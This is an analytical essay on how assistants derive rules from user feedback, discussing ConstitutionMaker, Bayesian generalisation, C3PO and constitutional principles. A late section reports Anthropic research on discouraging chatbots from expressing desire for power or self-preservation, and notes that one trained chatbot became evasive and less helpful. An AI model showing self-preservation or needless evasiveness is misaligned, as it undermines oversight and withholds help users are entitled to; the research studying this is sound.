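Suppose a rule tells the reviewer to flag any contract with an initial term of more than 24 months. The rule passes if the limit comes from a professional standard, but fails if the rewriting model inferred the limit from three failed cases that all ran longer than 24 months. The wording can be identical either way, and in Wahi's words "provenance, not phrasing" separates the two.

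No mechanical check can determine from a sentence where it came from, so Wahi has another language model, called the Teacher, judge this, without claiming that it is reliable. The Teacher also looks for cruder signs of memorising. It rejects a new instruction that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case, or that contains an identifier found in only one case. The system logged 13 rejections and reversals over about fifty rounds of rewriting. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Wahi concludes that nothing in the text of a change shows how it will behave. His test suites were small, and he did not test the approach on open-ended conversation.

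The test can also be applied to chatbot rules, such as those from the ConstitutionMaker studies. One person wrote, "Before recommending a restaurant, ask the user for their location." The rule is specific, but it passes because it still makes sense without the original conversation. Almost no one has a use for a restaurant that is too far away to visit.

P2's rule "Provide >= 10 recommendations" rightly fails. The number came from his wish for more dog-friendly hotels on one occasion, and nothing about travel makes ten the right number. A search for copied details would not have caught the rule, because it contains no hotel, dog or place name. It comes from a single case but is far too broad, which shows that a rule's origin and its scope are separate matters.

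The budget rule passes, which is a more serious problem for the test. Most people have a limit on what they can spend on a holiday, so the rule would still be correct if P7's conversation were replaced by any other. The rule against walnut cake also passes, since a person with a nut allergy should never eat it. Wahi's test detects rules that are false outside the original case, but it misses those that are true but incomplete, as most over-specific rules are when the feedback behind them was sound. His system has a separate safeguard that reruns the test cases after each change and undoes the change if the pass rate has dropped. That would have caught the budget rule if the test cases had scored the other questions. Participants in the ConstitutionMaker study had no such test cases.

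### Personal taste

The test gives no answer in the cases of P9 and P2. P9 asked FoodBot which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust, and it named one. He disliked the reply and chose as his reason that it said nothing about the other places. The tool produced a rule that when a user asks about a specific attribute of a list of items, the chatbot should cover all the items that have it. P2 had the opposite complaint. He asked VacationBot which place on a list it recommended, and it gave the merits of all of them, so he wrote a rule requiring a single recommendation.

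The two men asked for much the same thing and got opposite replies, and each wanted roughly what the other had received. No standard for recommending restaurants settles who was right. Replacing P9's conversation with another one doesn't help, because whether the rule would still be correct depends on whether P9 would still want a comparison. That depends on how broadly he meant his criticism to apply, which the test was meant to help determine. A contract reviewer can look up a standard that exists outside the test cases, but in matters of taste the standard is what the user wants, and the tool has usually seen only one of the user's reactions.

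Where a rule came from still matters for taste, but as a fact about the person. A system could store the same sentence for someone who asks for ANSI C once, for one snippet, and for someone who always needs it because of an old compiler. Only the original exchange could distinguish the two cases, which is a reason to keep it, as Zhou and colleagues do. *MemBubble* likewise requires its judge to quote the shortest passage that supports a memory.

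How broad a rule should be also depends on the kind of reason behind it. If the reason is a nut allergy, a model can use general medical knowledge to extend a rule about walnuts to other nuts, or at least recognise that it should ask. No such knowledge exists for a dislike of walnut cake, which might extend to walnuts, dry cakes or every heavy dessert, or might have lasted only for that one conversation.

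## What one exchange reveals about what the user wants

The complaint about walnut cake is typical, because most feedback on a single reply leaves it open which rule the user wants. The argument for this has three premises:

1. One reply fits many possible rules.
2. The feedback names only one feature of the reply.
3. The model that writes the rule has to choose among the rules that fit.

If all three hold, the exchange can't determine the rule by itself. The model must also use other information, such as its general knowledge or its guess about why the user mentioned this feature. The guess may still be good, so the disagreement is mostly about how good it is likely to be.

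A single chatbot reply can fit several rules. P7 praised a VacationBot reply for asking questions and ended up with a rule about budgets. The reply had asked about his budget and other things before recommending anything, and a rule requiring any of these behaviours would have produced much the same reply. Petridis and colleagues compare their tool to software that writes a program from sample inputs and outputs, where the same ambiguity arises. If the sample turns 2 into 4, the program might add two, double the number or square it. Such software can usually check with the user which program they meant.

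The premise about feedback is only partly true. P4's complaint about "the user's interests", for example, already covered many topics. Someone who writes "always find out what I need before you suggest anything" has more or less written the rule. But a user who clicks the praise button doesn't identify which feature they liked until they pick or type a reason.

ConstitutionMaker stores a single sentence and can't record uncertainty about what P7's praise meant, so the model has to choose one explanation. A human travel agent who heard the same praise could keep several explanations in mind and find out later which was right.

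### A worked example with three rules

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who learn a concept from a few examples. In the Bayesian account, the learner starts with several candidate concepts and a prior for each, which is its probability before any example. After an example, the learner multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that example if the candidate is right. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior, the candidate's probability after the example. In symbols, with h for a candidate and x for the example:

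P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) × P(h′)

For P7, the candidates are rules about what VacationBot should ask before it suggests a holiday. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three. "Ask about the budget" covers one topic. "Ask about constraints" covers five (budget, dates, trip length, number of travellers and accessibility). "Gather any context" covers twenty, including those five. Suppose also that the priors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, with the first low because few people want a travel adviser to ask only about money.

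The evidence from a question about the budget depends on how the question came up. Suppose someone wanted to teach a rule and chose the budget at random from the topics it covers. The likelihood of that choice is one divided by the number of topics, so it is 1 for the budget rule, 1/5 for the rule covering five topics and 1/20 for the broadest rule. Multiplying these by the priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02, which add up to 0.22. Dividing each product by 0.22 gives posteriors of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09.

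Psychologists use the term strong sampling for the assumption that an example was picked to illustrate the rule. Under this assumption, an example that fits both a narrow and a broad rule supports the narrow one more, which is called the size principle. Under weak sampling, the example was not picked to illustrate the rule, so it only eliminates rules that it contradicts. All three rules include a question about the budget, so under weak sampling they have the same likelihood and the posteriors equal the priors.

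| Rule | Topics | Prior | Budget, picked to teach | Budget twice, picked to teach | Budget, then dates, picked to teach | Budget, not picked to teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the budget | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ask about constraints | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gather any context | 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

With strong sampling, the two narrower rules tie after one example. A second example about budgets makes the narrow rule clearly the most probable, because the likelihoods become 1, 1/25 and 1/400, while a second example about dates eliminates it. With weak sampling, the narrow rule's probability stays at 0.10 however many budget questions come up.

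A learner can also use these probabilities without choosing a rule. To predict whether P7 would welcome a question about dates, it adds up the posteriors of all the rules that include dates. After one budget example, the probability is 0.55 with strong sampling and 0.90 with weak sampling. A tool that has to write one sentence can't average like this. If it writes the budget rule under weak sampling, it drops a question the user would probably have wanted.

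### Who chose the example

A chatbot's reply usually fits weak sampling better. VacationBot asked about the budget before P7 had given any feedback, and he only reacted to what he saw. Similarly, the chatbot happened to suggest walnut cake, and the person with a nut allergy didn't choose it as an example of what to avoid.

Word learning is a close parallel. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain how adults and children can learn a new word from one or a few examples by combining them with what they already know about likely meanings. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes an experiment in which the same two psychologists varied who chose the examples. Learners had to decide whether "wug" meant any circle with lines in it or only a blue one. They were much more likely to choose the blue circles when a teacher had picked the objects than when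 they had picked the objects themselves and the teacher had only confirmed the name. Feedback on a chatbot resembles the second case, since the chatbot produces the reply and the user marks it as good or bad.

The effect seems to be real but weaker than it first appeared. Lewis and Frank tried to replicate it in five experiments, four online and one in person. Overall, people again generalised more narrowly from a knowledgeable teacher's examples, but the difference was smaller than in the original study. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested how people decide which other things share a property. They followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently. The principle itself has broader support. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual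 domains*, found support for it across a varied collection of datasets. They describe it as an additional assumption that theories of generalisation need in order to handle several examples.

People may not fully adopt either assumption. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, treat strong and weak sampling as the two ends of a scale. In their model, θ is the probability that an example is strongly sampled, |h| is the number of cases the candidate covers and |X| is the number of all possible cases. For a candidate that fits the example, the likelihood is:

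(1 − θ) × 1/|X| + θ × 1/|h|

In two experiments with simple one-dimensional judgements, most people's answers fitted a mixture, but people varied widely in how much weight they gave each end.

In the holiday example, even a little strong sampling makes the narrow rule much more probable. With twenty possible topics and θ at 0.5, one budget example raises the probability of the budget rule from 0.10 to about 0.39, and the two broader rules end at about 0.46 and 0.15. With θ at only 0.1, the budget rule still rises to about 0.22. A model that writes rules would therefore lean towards the narrow rule unless it was almost certain that the user was not teaching by example.

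Repeated examples can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is from four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, all with about 4.5 per cent alcohol. A learner who treated these as four independent examples would infer that all beers fall between 4 and 5 per cent, and would be surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5. Two replies in one conversation are not fully independent either, since they come from the same chatbot and respond to the same request. If both ask about the budget and the user likes both, the evidence for a budget rule is weaker than the 0.83 in the table.

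### Why "ask about X" can become "ask only about X"

The size principle is one reason why people take a single named item to be the only one meant. Spencer, Perone and colleagues describe a learner who sees several Dalmatians and hears someone call each of them a "fep". The learner should conclude that the word refers to Dalmatians, not dogs in general. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if it referred to all dogs, it would be a "suspicious coincidence" that every example was a Dalmatian.

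A similar inference applies to instructions. If a manager tells a new employee to ask customers about their budget, the employee can reasonably assume that the manager thought about what to ask and chose the budget. A manager who also cared about dates would probably have mentioned them. This inference depends on the manager having considered the other topics.

The budget rule began with a question that VacationBot happened to ask, but it is worded in the prompt as a deliberate instruction, with no sign of how it came about. A model that takes it as deliberate may conclude that the other questions don't matter. In terms of the worked example, a weakly sampled example now looks strongly sampled.

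This may be why VacationBot stopped asking its other questions, but Petridis and colleagues did not test it. The model may instead have given extra weight to the one question the prompt mentioned. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the budget is only an example could help compare the two explanations. If VacationBot then resumed asking its other questions, the explanation based on deliberate instructions would look more likely.

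### Whether there was a wish to discover

The Bayesian calculation includes the assumption that one of the candidate rules is right, so enough evidence would eventually reveal it. But some people who give feedback may not have a rule in mind.

P9, who disliked FoodBot's answer about pizzerias, may be one of them. He knew that he didn't like the answer but, as he said afterwards, "didn't really know how to put it into words yet". He chose a suggested reason that criticised the reply for leaving out the other places "that the user asked about", but he had asked only for the one with the best thin crust. After the tool turned that reason into a rule, the new replies compared the crusts.

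Petridis and colleagues see this as a move from a quick, intuitive reaction to a deliberate one. In their view, P9 already had a reason and the list helped him find it. But he may have had only the reaction, and the list supplied the reason. If the list had offered "this response does not explain why the crust is the best", he might have clicked on that, and the rule would have required the chatbot to justify its recommendations. He later said this was one of many possible reasons, which fits both accounts. The study did not show the same person the same reply with different lists, which would help to distinguish them.

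If P9 had no rule in mind, the tool could not have inferred one, no matter how good its model was. The rule may still suit him, because he saw the new replies and could reject them. But his acceptance is the only evidence that it matches his wishes, and he might have accepted a quite different rule just as readily.

The same doubt applies to praise in general, since participants almost always took a suggested reason for praise but usually wrote their own for critique. They may have critiqued only when they disliked all three candidate replies, and otherwise praised their favourite. That would explain the difference better than convenience alone, because the list of suggestions was just as easy to use for critique. Praise could therefore mean little more than that a reply was better than the other two.

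The information in a preference of that kind lies in the differences between the replies. P5 noticed one reply's mention of young children only because the other two lacked it. However, as Petridis and colleagues describe the tool, the prompt that suggests reasons includes the selected reply but not the others. The missing replies could have mattered for P7. If the other two had recommended destinations straight away, the obvious difference would have been that his favourite asked questions. If they had asked questions about everything except money, the budget question would have stood out, and the narrow rule would have been a reasonable guess.

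The evidence a click provides also depends on which reasons are on the list. Suppose "it asked about the budget" was the only reason on P7's list that mentioned questions. He would probably have clicked on it whichever of the three rules he wanted, so the posteriors stay at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Now suppose the list also included "it gathered context first", and people who want one of the broader rules would choose that reason four times out of five. Clicking on the budget reason would then raise the probability of the narrow rule from 0.1 to about 0.36. Without a record of the rejected reasons, nobody can tell later which case applied.

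### Editing, history and prior knowledge

Defenders of tools like ConstitutionMaker can point out that the user sees the rule and can change it. Petridis and colleagues accept that the feedback is ambiguous and expect the user to "inspect and edit" the rule. One participant, P11, liked having a draft to improve, even when it was only "50% of the way there". For users who know what they want, this largely answers the argument, because changing "budget" to "budget, dates and interests" takes a few seconds.

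Reviewing a rule helps less when the rule is incomplete but not wrong. P7 did want VacationBot to ask about the budget, so he would have seen no mistake in the rule, and the paper mentions no edit. To widen it, he would have had to think of other questions that later users might need. P9 had even less to go on, because he had no wording of his own to compare with the tool's.

The conversation history can supply some of what the feedback leaves out. If the user has already asked for the cheapest possible holiday, they are more likely to want to discuss only money. With priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the budget rule starts as the most probable, without any assumption about teaching. The history can also favour a broader rule. If the reply that P7 praised also asked about dates, and his praise covered the whole reply, then the narrow rule is eliminated, and with strong sampling the rule about constraints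 has a probability of about 0.95. But praise for a reply may not apply to all of it, so the model still has to guess which parts the user liked.

ConstitutionMaker also uses the history late, only after the user has chosen a reason, and P7's reason mentioned only the budget. The tool then uses the history to make the rule more specific, so it is more likely to add detail than to correct a reason that was too narrow.

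The strongest reply is that language models have learned a great deal about what people want. Xu and Tenenbaum's account explains why one example can be enough for a learner with good priors. A model's priors should reflect that travel agents ask about more than money, so the worked example gives the budget rule a prior of only 0.1.

Experiments on how models generalise give this reply mixed support. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task in which people work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from objects that vary in size, colour and shape. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both". Across four experiments, language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best Bayesian models of the task. But people doing this task receive the correct labels after every set of objects,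 so they accumulate evidence that a single criticised reply doesn't provide.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied generalization from only one example. They used the number game, in which the player sees one or more numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples, asked it about every number, averaged its answers over ten runs, and compared them with existing data from human players.

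After a single example such as 15, people extended the concept both to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a rule, such as multiples of five. The model mostly stayed with 15 itself. With three examples it found rules much as people did, and with four its answers matched a standard Bayesian model about as closely as people's did.

Bazigaran and Sohn also removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version came closest to each set of answers. They measured distance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical patterns of answers. A version without priors, which picks the candidate with the highest likelihood, was the best match for o1-mini (0.42) and the worst match for people (0.66). In the holiday case, such a learner would choose the budget rule after one example, because that rule's likelihood is 1, compared with 1/5 and 1/20 for the others. It would not take into account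 that hardly anyone wants only that.

This only loosely resembles what happened to P7. The number game has no user who wants something, and the prompts encouraged direct yes-or-no answers. The o1-mini model dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model generalised less well than o1-mini in the same study, so results also varied among models from roughly the same period.

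Even if a current model writes a narrow rule, we can't identify the cause from that rule alone. Navarro and colleagues show that a stronger belief in strong sampling and a prior that favours small concepts have very similar effects on a single judgement. To tell them apart, we need to see how the learner's answers change over several sets of examples. The distinction matters because a model that wrongly treats the chatbot's reply as an example chosen to teach it might improve if the prompt explained who wrote the reply, while a model with narrow priors might not.

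### Telling general faults from personal taste

To use its prior knowledge, a model has to recognise what kind of feedback it has received. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested part of this ability. They extracted users' critical remarks from real conversations and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether acting on each remark would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Remarks about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing information counted as general. Requests such as "make it shorter" did not, and neither did anything specific to the user's circumstances, as in the example of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan.

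The model classed 47.9 per cent of the remarks as general. A human annotator then reviewed 165 of its verdicts and marked 86.1 per cent correct and 7.3 per cent incorrect. The remaining 6.7 per cent concerned subjects that the annotator didn't know well enough to judge. Excluding those, the annotator marked about 92 per cent correct. However, the annotator could see the model's verdict and explanation, so they were more likely to agree than if they had judged independently.

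The result suggests that a model can usually tell a mistake from a matter of taste. For a personal assistant, though, what matters is whether the same user would want the change again. "Make it shorter" fails Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test because other users may prefer long answers, but the person who wrote it could always want short ones. The pasta request might come from a vegan or from someone with a vegan guest that evening, and the label "personal" covers both. The test is closer to what is needed when writing rules for a chatbot like VacationBot, because those rules are supposed to serve future users. But the researchers removed positive feedback before they began, so their results provide no evidence about praise, which was the source of the budget rule.

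In other experiments, they measured how much feedback adds to what a model can work out alone. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without simulated feedback. Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 per cent of the errors on a set of hard prompts, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. Feedback that explained the fix added about 9 percentage points, feedback that only described the problem added about 6, and the word "wrong" alone added about 3. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the corresponding gains were about 32, 17 and 10 points.

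The high starting figure supports the case for prior knowledge, at least where an answer can be objectively right or wrong. The gains show that more explicit feedback still helps, though the task was to repair one reply, not to write a rule for later ones.

A model may also fail to recognise when feedback has helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revised replies from real conversations. In each pair, according to an automatic check, only the version written with the user's feedback had dealt with the complaint. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that version in only 34 per cent of 215 cases. This result depends on the automatic check, whose agreement with a human annotator on real conversations was not far above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The check was much more reliable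 on the answers with inserted errors (0.81), but Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose correctly in only 54.6 per cent of 205 such cases. A model choosing between candidate rules might make similar mistakes and prefer a well-worded rule to one that captured the user's complaint, but the researchers compared only replies.

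## How specificity trades against coverage

How broad a rule should be depends on how often a narrow rule would miss a situation the user cared about, how often a broad one would change replies that were fine, and how much harm each mistake does.

### An invented example with 100 conversations

Suppose VacationBot has 100 conversations. In 50 of them it would suggest a holiday without asking something it needed to know, and P7 would want it to ask. In the other 50 its replies are already fine, either because it asks enough or because the user only wants a fact, such as the currency in Japan. P7's praise could lead to any of these rules:

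- A narrow rule tells VacationBot to ask about the budget before it suggests a holiday. This improves 10 conversations, those in which the budget was the only thing missing. Suppose for now that it changes nothing else.
- A middle rule tells it to ask about the budget, dates and interests. This changes 45 conversations and improves 40 of them. The other 5 users had already given these details and have to repeat them.
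- A broad rule tells it to ask five questions before every reply. This changes all 100 conversations and improves 50.

Each wanted use of a rule adds 1 to its score, and each unwanted use subtracts h, the harm of one unwanted use relative to the gain from one wanted use. If h is 2, one unwanted use cancels two wanted ones. Coverage is the share of the 50 intended conversations that the rule improves.

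| Rule | Wanted uses | Unwanted uses | Coverage | Score | Score if h = 0.1 | Score if h = 1 | Score if h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 0 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 40 | 5 | 80% | 40 − 5h | 39.5 | 35 | 0 |
| Broad | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 − 50h | 45 | 0 | −350 |

The broad rule is best when h is below about 0.22, because 50 − 50h is then more than 40 − 5h. The middle rule is best from there up to h = 6, where 40 − 5h falls to 10. Above that, the narrow rule is best.

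Real cases can fall anywhere on this scale. For someone with a nut allergy, a wanted use of a rule may prevent an allergic reaction, while an unwanted use only rules out a recipe they could have eaten, so h is close to zero and a broad rule makes sense. With the notes that let Claude act without asking, a wanted use saves the user one confirmation, but an unwanted use might delete something they needed, so h could be in the hundreds. The model that writes the rule has to estimate both h and the intended scope, and the exchange may contain little evidence about either.

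The middle rule is best here for any h from 0.22 to 6, so a rough idea of h would be enough to choose it. The range is this wide because the rule's boundary is in nearly the right place. If the rule improved only 30 conversations and had 15 unwanted uses, it would be best only for h between about 0.57 and 1.33. A model that can't tell how far the user's wish extends may have no good middle rule, and then the choice between the narrow and broad rules depends heavily on h.

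The narrow rule can score below its previous minimum of 10 if it displaces something the chatbot already did well, as P7's budget rule did. Suppose that in 15 of the 50 conversations that were already fine, VacationBot used to ask several useful questions and now asks only about money. If each of these conversations lowers the score by 1, the narrow rule scores 10 − 15 = −5, which is worse than having no rule. Its coverage is still 20 per cent. The middle rule is now the best choice up to h = 8, and above that storing no rule is better.

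A user could also reach full coverage with several narrow rules. If each one covered 10 new conversations, five would cover all 50 without any unwanted uses. But the user would have to notice and report five separate faults, and the longer list would make the model more likely to fail to apply a rule.

The number of rules also depends on the task. *MAC* (2026) presents a system in which several model agents learn a list of rules for marking private information in documents. The lists averaged about nine rules, with 12 for financial texts and between seven and eight for legal and medical ones. The paper attributes the difference to the private details in financial texts, which were shorter and more thinly spread, so the model needed more separate rules to locate them exactly. With a small model of 3 billion parameters, the lists contained repetitive and overly short rules, and the agent that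 decided on changes tended to add new rules. A model with 14 billion parameters had much less of this trouble. Collecting narrow rules one at a time therefore works better if the model can also recognise when two of them belong together.

### An experiment that measured both sides

Researchers have not treated the scope of feedback as a central problem. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that improve AI agents through feedback in natural language. It lists four challenges that cut across the field (feedback quality, tool design, hostile feedback and the lack of formal guarantees), but does not include how widely a piece of feedback should apply.

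Stephan and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in February 2024. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the feedback to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters that is far weaker than current leading models. For each piece of feedback, they tested the model on in-scope questions, where the feedback should change the reply, and on near-scope and out-of-scope questions, where it should not.

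They compared several ways of applying the feedback, including their own training method, C3PO. In C3PO, GPT-4 first lists categories of questions related to the feedback, then writes in-scope and near-scope questions for each one. The out-of-scope questions come from an existing public collection. Mistral answers every question without the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback, which produces pairs of old and new answers.

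The training has to teach the model to prefer the new answers in scope and keep the old ones elsewhere. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that is lower the closer the model comes to the goal:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much it matters that the model keeps its old answers. The two kinds of loss, averaged over the questions, are:

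- L_SFT = −log π(y | x)
- L_DPO = −log σ( log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x, and π₀ is the same probability before training. L_SFT is low when the model is still likely to give its old answer. L_DPO is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In L_DPO, y⁺ is the revised answer, y⁻ is the original one, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. L_DPO is low when training has made the revised answer more likely relative to the original.

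Stephan and colleagues found that both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, had to be above zero, and they set λ₁ to 0.2. When they raised λ₂ above 0.1, the model followed the feedback much less often where it applied and overgeneralized only slightly less. So even with thousands of examples showing where the feedback applied, they had to give up some coverage to protect the other replies.

### What the scores show

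The researchers scored each method by comparing its new replies with the original model's replies. A score of 1 meant the new reply followed the feedback much better, 0 meant no difference, and −1 meant the original reply followed it much better. GPT-4 judged most of the replies, but simple automatic checks were enough for 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length.

S_in is the average score on in-scope questions. S_out is the average size of the change, positive or negative, on near-scope and out-of-scope questions. The overall score is (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2. A model that ignored the feedback would score about 0 on both S_in and S_out, giving an overall score of about 0.5, so the methods should be compared with 0.5 rather than zero.

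| Method | S_in (higher is better) | S_out (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Training on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
| Training on the revised answers and on old answers to other questions | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
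| DPO on in-scope questions only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt, as ConstitutionMaker does with its rules, led to the highest S_in but also to large changes in replies that should have stayed the same, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. When the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, S_out fell by half, but S_in fell by about 40 per cent and the overall score barely changed. The model had become more cautious but not much better at telling which questions the feedback applied to. Compared with plain prompting, C3PO lowered S_in by 0.114 and S_out by 0.353.

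A model trained with DPO only on in-scope questions scored below 0.5, which by this measure is worse than ignoring the feedback. Its training included only cases where its behaviour should change. A tool that makes a rule from one criticised reply has a similar limitation, because its only example is one where the user wanted a change. However, DPO changes the model itself, whereas a rule in a prompt does not.

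The overall score weights S_in and S_out equally, but h may differ between users. If half of a user's conversations are in scope, the net benefit is proportional to S_in − h × S_out, which is 0.677 − 0.503h for plain prompting and 0.563 − 0.150h for C3PO. Plain prompting is therefore better when h is below about 0.32, and C3PO is better above that. Ignoring the feedback is better than plain prompting when h exceeds about 1.35, and better than C3PO when h exceeds about 3.75.

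Feedback often applies to a much smaller share of conversations. If only one in ten is in scope, ignoring the feedback beats plain prompting once h exceeds 0.15 and beats C3PO once h exceeds about 0.42. A rule with a small intended scope therefore needs a much more accurate boundary than one that applies half the time, because it can do harm in more conversations.

These thresholds are only rough, because S_out is an imperfect measure of harm. The average includes near-scope questions, which GPT-4 wrote to be misleadingly similar to the in-scope ones. Most users would ask fewer of these, so S_out probably overstates how often plain prompting would go wrong. It also counts harmless changes. If a user asks for no emojis in emails to their boss and the model also leaves them out of a recipe, S_out rises even if the user doesn't mind.

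Stephan and colleagues also combined pairs of feedback. C3PO stores what the model learns in a small set of extra weights, so they trained one set for each piece of feedback and added the two together. Across ten pairs, the combined model followed each piece almost as well as before the sets were combined and did not overgeneralize more. They tested only pairs, but if this also held for dozens of rules, narrow rules would not have to compete for the model's attention in one prompt.

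### What C3PO would do with a rule that is too narrow

Unlike a critique of a single reply, each piece of feedback in this experiment stated its own scope. The instruction about Python coding questions, for example, specifies most of what ConstitutionMaker has to infer. The results therefore concern applying feedback beyond its stated scope, and the experiment did not test whether that scope was what a user wanted.

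C3PO might even make things worse when a rule is over-specific. GPT-4 chooses the in-scope and near-scope questions from the wording of the feedback. If the feedback is "Do not suggest walnut cake", a request for almond biscuits could be a near-scope question, since it resembles the in-scope ones but falls outside the wording. C3PO would then train the model to keep its old answer and suggest the biscuits, so more effective training would make the model suggest them more reliably to a user with a nut allergy.

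A model that stretches a rule beyond its wording can sometimes make up for a rule that is too narrow. If the rule mentions only walnuts, the tendency behind plain prompting's high S_out might lead the model to avoid almonds too. But the researchers couldn't measure this, because in their near-scope questions the user wanted no change. They would have needed a second group of questions, where the user wanted the change but the feedback's wording didn't cover it.

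### One general principle or many specific ones

In the experiments so far, feedback limited the rule to certain situations. Developers who write a constitution for training face the same trade-off on a larger scale. They can either list the faults they want to avoid or state one general aim and rely on the model to generalise from it.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared specific and general principles for discouraging chatbots from expressing five traits, such as a desire for power or for self-preservation. The specific constitution had four principles for each trait, while the general one had nine variations on "do what's best for humanity", such as choosing the reply that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

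The researchers trained a preference model for each constitution to score replies. A language model wrote pairs of replies to questions about the traits, and a second model used a randomly chosen principle to pick the better one. The preference model learned from these choices. In one version of the experiment, both preference models learned from the same questions and reply pairs, so only the principles differed. The researchers then tested the preference models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, in which one answer expressed a trait and the other did not.

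For some traits, the model trained on the general principles did almost as well as the one trained on the specific principles. It did worst on insistence on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. A model can therefore fail to apply a general principle to a case that the principle covers.

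The general constitution also worked only with the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters. Results with the specific constitution improved sharply at that size too, but a 52-billion-parameter model could already use it to detect the simpler traits, such as a stated desire for power. These are 2023 models, and size is a poor guide to the ability of current ones, but the result still suggests that a weaker model needs more of the detail spelled out.

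The general principles worked better on ordinary harmful replies, which neither constitution mentioned directly. The 175-billion-parameter preference model trained on them recognised such replies more accurately than either the model trained on the specific principles or the one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. As the researchers made the trait model larger, it got better at the five traits but less accurate on ordinary harm. This resembles what happened to VacationBot when a rule about budgets pushed out its other questions, although a preference model only scores replies and the cause may be different.

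The general principles had unwanted effects as well. Kundu and colleagues used the preference models to train chatbots, and the one trained only on the general principles became evasive after about 250 training steps. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it advised the user to consult human experts. It also became steadily less helpful. A second version, whose preference model had also learned from human judgements of helpfulness, avoided this and was nearly as harmless as a chatbot trained with a longer list of principles about harm. Both versions declined to give an opinion on subjects such as immigration, although no principle mentioned neutrality. A developer might welcome this neutrality but could not have predicted it from the wording of the principles.

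Kundu and colleagues conclude that a general principle may save developers from writing a long list, while specific ones give finer control over particular harms. They also warn that a model trained on a general principle can fail in unpredictable ways, because it relies on its own idea of what is good for humanity, which depends on its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) interprets their results in the same way and adds that the resulting bias towards certain perspectives can be hard to detect before anyone uses the model. By contrast, someone who knows about the nut allergy can see what is wrong with the rule against walnut cake by reading it.

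Developers can also start with a long list and shorten it. *C3AI* (2025) describes a statistical method for selecting the most informative principles, which reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training. The method kept principles labelled "Humanity First" and "Benevolent Intent", but also four separate principles about cultural sensitivity, so it did not simply favour the broadest ones.

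The findings about constitutions apply only partly to rules that come from feedback. People wrote the constitutions' principles deliberately to avoid the same harms in every conversation, so a general principle was unlikely to be too broad. Even the specific principles were much broader than most rules drawn from one chatbot reply. "Avoid expressing a desire for power" applies to any conversation where the subject might come up, and neither constitution contained anything as narrow as a rule against one cake.

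### Telling the model to generalise

A model that writes rules from feedback can also be told to make them general. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, did this with a large collection of comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two replies and explained why. The researchers found many of the reasons too narrow to use as principles, for example because they referred to a particular prompt. They told GPT-4.1 mini to turn the reasons into "generally applicable principles" and to leave out the specific things people had discussed. ConstitutionMaker instead prompts its model for a specific, conditional principle.

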